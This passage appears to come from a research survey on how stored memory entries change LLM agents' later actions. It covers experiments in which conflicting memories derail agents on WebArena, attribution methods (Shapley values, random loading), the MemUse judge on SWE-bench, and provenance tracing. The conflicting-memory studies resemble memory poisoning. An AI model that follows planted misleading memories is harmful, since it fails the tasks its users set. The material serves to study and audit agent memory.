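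In one task, the agent has to review a product. The helpful memory tells it to go to the product's page. The conflicting memory recommends the account dashboard instead and warns that the form on the product page often fails to load. The researchers varied when the agent could see the memory:

- In the early schedule, the memory is visible only at the first step.
- In the persistent schedule, it is visible at every step.
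- In the late schedule, it first appears at the third step.

The Entry–Propagation–Recovery framework covers whether a stored memory changes the first action it could affect (entry), whether that change carries forward (propagation), and whether the agent gets back to a correct path (recovery).

On 77 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, conflicting memory reduced success most when it was always visible. It lowered the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B by 20.8 percentage points, about 2.4 times the effect of showing it only once. Memory shown late in a task had little effect, probably because a typical task took only about seven steps and the agent had already settled on an approach.

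Another model judged whether the agent's first action followed the wrong advice. On the tasks where it did, success rates changed as follows:

| Model | Followed the wrong advice | Success on those tasks without the memory | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
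| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

Chen and colleagues call this a compliance trap. The models followed the wrong advice about equally often, but doing so lowered the success rates of the more capable models more. This is partly because a model that rarely succeeds has little to lose. But Qwen3.5-27B also lost a larger share of its success rate on these tasks, about half, compared with about a tenth for the smallest Gemma model. Only the drops for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B were clearly larger than expected by chance.

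The researchers chose the 77 tasks because their outcomes changed when an agent saw a memory. This selection exaggerates the effect, so they built 231 longer tasks without it. On these, persistent conflicting memory lowered the success rate by 9.5 to 26.0 points. A memory about an unrelated task changed it by at most 2.6 points, so the damage came from the conflicting memory's content rather than from the added text.

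On WebArena, agents usually did not recover after persistent conflicting memory had changed their course. Their actions later rejoined those of the run without memory in about 13% of cases for the Qwen models and 32% for the Gemma models. Telling Qwen3.5-27B to verify the memory before acting reduced the damage on the longer tasks by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful memories by 11.0 points.

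A change in the agent's action can also be an improvement. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gave agents records of earlier corrections. When a record matched the current decision, it changed the action 29% of the time and did harm 3% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the records, pairing them with the wrong decisions, the records changed the action 21% of the time but did harm 17% of the time.

Paired runs can also test whether the wording of a memory affects a later action. In *When Interpretations Persist*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that watches video and tracks where the user is looking. When asked what the user looked at, the assistant might store only its direct answer, such as a tomato, or add an interpretation, such as that the user was preparing to cut it. For each later question, the researchers retrieved the same three earlier events in each run and varied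 only the assistant's descriptions of them.

When all three stored answers were wrong, they turned a correct prediction into a wrong one in 7.3% of cases. Adding free-form interpretations raised this to 13.7%. When the stored answers were right, they corrected a wrong prediction in 41.5% of all cases, and adding interpretations raised this to 50.6%. A format that separated observations from inferences and uncertain claims kept most of this benefit (47.9%) and reduced the harm to 6.0%. These differences came from how the assistant had written an event down, so deleting the event would not have revealed them.

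### Estimating an entry's effect from many runs

Chen and colleagues gave each agent a single memory, so they knew which memory to credit for a change in its later actions. If a scaffold loads ten memories, there are 1,024 possible subsets, and running the agent with each one would be very expensive.

Shapley values, which Shah uses to divide responsibility between steps, can also divide it between memories. In the backup example, we imagine adding the notes one at a time in every possible order. Whichever reminder is added first produces the backup and the other adds nothing, so each reminder gets a value of ½. The note about spreadsheets gets zero. This method fixes the problem with deleting one entry at a time, but it requires runs with different combinations of entries.

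*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) reduces the computation by running the model on a random sample of combinations. *MemLens* (2026) also estimates Shapley values, using a judge model to score how useful each set of memories is. According to a later paper by Xu, Li and Xu, *MemLens* measures the effect on a smaller stand-in model, which may not use a memory in the same way as the agent.

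It would be cheaper to use the agent's existing logs, which record which entries the scaffold loaded and whether the task succeeded. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proved that these logs can't determine the value of any entry if the scaffold always loads the same number of them. In the simplest case, each entry adds a fixed amount to the chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = v_0 + \sum_{i \in R} v_i$$

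Here $R$ is the set of loaded entries and $v_0$ is the success rate with no memory. Suppose the scaffold always loads three entries and the agent succeeds 70% of the time. The log would look the same whether $v_0$ is 0.4 and each entry adds 0.1, $v_0$ is 0.7 and the entries do nothing, or $v_0$ is 1.0 and each entry subtracts 0.1. More runs don't help, because every run loads three entries. The log might still show that one entry is more useful than another, but not whether either is better than no memory.

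Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found that none could be used to determine the value of a single memory. The remedy is to vary how many entries the scaffold loads, share one store between questions, and sometimes load relevant entries that the scaffold has rarely used. On a collection of HotpotQA questions, this raised the share of memories with a determinable value from 0.1% to 79.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points. If two entries always appear together, researchers can determine at most their combined value from the log.

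Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, load some entries at random. The scaffold fills most of the available slots in the usual way and reserves the rest for entries from a chosen pool. With 90 runs, two reserved slots and a pool of 32, each entry appears in a reserved slot five or six times. Its estimated effect is the difference in average success between the runs where it appeared there and the runs where it didn't:

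$$\hat U(m) = \bar Y_{\text{shown}} - \bar Y_{\text{not shown}}$$

Loading stored entries into the context at random can reveal the value of entries that the scaffold would never have loaded. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, ordinary search never retrieved 54% of the memories needed to answer the questions. Deleting such a memory has no effect, but the agent might have used it if it had been in the context. Random loading separated needed from unneeded memories better than randomly deleting entries from the store, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.54.

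However, the researchers had made sure that the pool contained the memories relevant to the test questions. The three practical rules they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of these memories. An entry's value also depended heavily on the question, and no way of averaging its value over past questions predicted its value for new ones well.

All of these methods estimate an entry's average effect on success, which helps decide which entries to keep. To find out why an agent skipped a backup on a particular day, someone would have to restore that task and run it with and without the suspected note.

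### Following memories through 8,000 coding tasks

Rerunning a task for every loaded memory is often impractical, so *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) introduces MemUse, a tool that works from the record alone. A judge model compares each memory the agent received with what was already in the context, then follows the agent's later actions and their consequences. It rates whether the memory was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether this helped. The judge must cite the steps that support its ratings, and ordinary software checks that the judge has read the required parts of the record.

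They tested three memory systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. MemGovern supplies advice from past bug reports and fixes. Mem0 saves facts from the agent's earlier conversations. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general principles and lists of skills to every model call. Mem0 ran in two configurations, making four in all. The agent, which used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, ran all 500 tasks four times with each configuration, for a total of 8,000 episodes. Another 2,000 episodes ran without memory.

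| Memory system | Tasks solved | Added cost per task | Average share of delivered entries that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 73.4% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Mem0, local memory | 72.8% | 38.1% | 1.4% |
| Mem0, local and global memory | 72.7% | 37.7% | 1.4% |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | 293.2% | 28.5% |
| None | 73.0% | – | – |

Every success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without memory. Most entries were irrelevant, and the agent didn't act on, open or mention 51–80% of the relevant ones. Many of these unused entries contained information that was new to the agent, so redundancy explains only part of the result. The record doesn't support concluding either that memory had no effect or that it helped and harmed equally.

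The agent acted on 714 entries. The judge rated 421 of these uses as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and couldn't determine the effect of the other 213. The agent read about half of the entries at least one step before it first acted on them. A test of its immediate response would have missed these uses.

Whether an episode succeeded was a poor guide to whether a memory had helped or harmed the agent. Of the 383 episodes with helpful use, 89 (23.2%) still failed. In one, the agent used advice from MemGovern to repair part of a bug but then ignored the rest of the advice. Five of the 16 episodes with harmful use succeeded. In one of these, a skill written for a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of the code, but the agent recovered after a test ruled that part out.

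Comparing outcomes could also credit memory for successes it didn't cause. In 71 episodes, an agent with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed. The judge found helpful use of memory in only six of these episodes, and in 64 the agent hadn't acted on any memory. Chance could produce many such cases, since two runs without memory typically differed on about 36 of the 500 tasks.

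MemUse judges recorded behaviour and doesn't estimate what would have happened without the memory. In an example from the judge's instructions, a memory says that a function needs a delay between retries, and the agent then adds one. If the agent had already decided to add the delay, the judge gives the memory no credit. If the agent had only wondered whether a delay was needed, the judge leaves the memory's influence undetermined. If the agent had only looked at the code, the judge counts the memory as used, even though a capable agent might have worked out the fix unaided.

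The judge can also miss a memory's influence, because the record may not show it. In these tests, the judge saw the correct solution to each task, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use. Still, MemUse narrowed 8,000 episodes to 714 uses of a memory, and rerunning those tasks without the memory entry would be much more manageable than testing everything the agent received.

### Tracing an entry back to its source

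Once we suspect an entry, we also need to know where it came from. A provenance record links a memory to the conversation, document or tool result behind it and to the later calls that read it. If the note about skipping backups came from a session when the agent was working on a tiny test database, we could see from the record that someone had turned a reasonable exception into a general rule.

In the MemUse study, all 194 helpful uses of a Mem0 memory traced back to earlier tasks in the same run. Across Mem0 and TencentDB, 22% of the helpful entries whose source task had a known result came from tasks the agent had failed, so deleting everything it learned from failures would have removed useful advice. Two of MemGovern's entries accounted for seven of its ten harmful uses.

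But a record that the agent read a note before acting doesn't show that the note changed the action. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance methods, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a memory can influence a decision without justifying it: "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". A record of justification would leave out the false memory, which is what an investigator needs to find. None of the benchmarks they catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action.

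### Testing an entry when the model reads it

Activations could in principle show whether the model uses a memory entry when reading it. Researchers could test this by blocking later positions from attending to the entry's tokens and checking whether the probability of the action changes. Decoding the entry with a probe wouldn't be enough, since Mouseli and Moayedi found that an agent's action may not depend on information that a probe can recover.

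No published study seems to use activations to test whether an individual stored memory changed an agent's action. The closest is *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as they wrote facts to memory, decided whether to update existing entries, and answered questions from what the software retrieved. When an agent gave a wrong answer, the paper's method used internal features to identify which of these stages had failed. It was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model reading the record and 67.4% for a probe.

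This identifies the stage but not the entry, and one of their experiments suggests that finding the entry would be harder. Writing and answering both relied on a group of features in the late layers. Copying these features' activations from one example into an unrelated one often changed the model's prediction, but never to the answer from the first example. The features seem to reflect how the model uses its context in general rather than the content of a particular memory.

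*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) also uses hidden states to study false memories in agents. However, it keeps the memory fixed and changes the question, so it does not test whether the agent would have acted differently without the memory.

Activations may not add much to a simple rerun. Deleting an entry from the prompt and repeating the call gives nearly the same result as blocking attention to that entry at every layer, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Both methods also have trouble with duplicates, because when the context contains two reminders, deleting or blocking one leaves the other. Activations might help show how an entry influenced the action, for example whether it did so directly or through the agent's written reasoning.

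A probe that could predict from a single pass whether deleting a memory would change the action would be more useful, because it could check every entry without reruns. But Karvonen and colleagues found that activation tools didn't help models predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and deleting a memory is an edit of that kind. Their tools weren't built for this, so a probe trained on the results of many deletions might do better.

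An activation test run when the agent first reads a memory entry could also miss an effect that appears later. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) swapped the memories of robots that had to move objects. Early in the task, readouts of the robot's behaviour didn't reveal which target it would choose, yet it later went to the target its memory specified in all 24 continuations with each memory. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the activation test at later steps, but by then compaction may have removed the entry from the context, leaving its advice only in a summary or plan that the agent wrote earlier.
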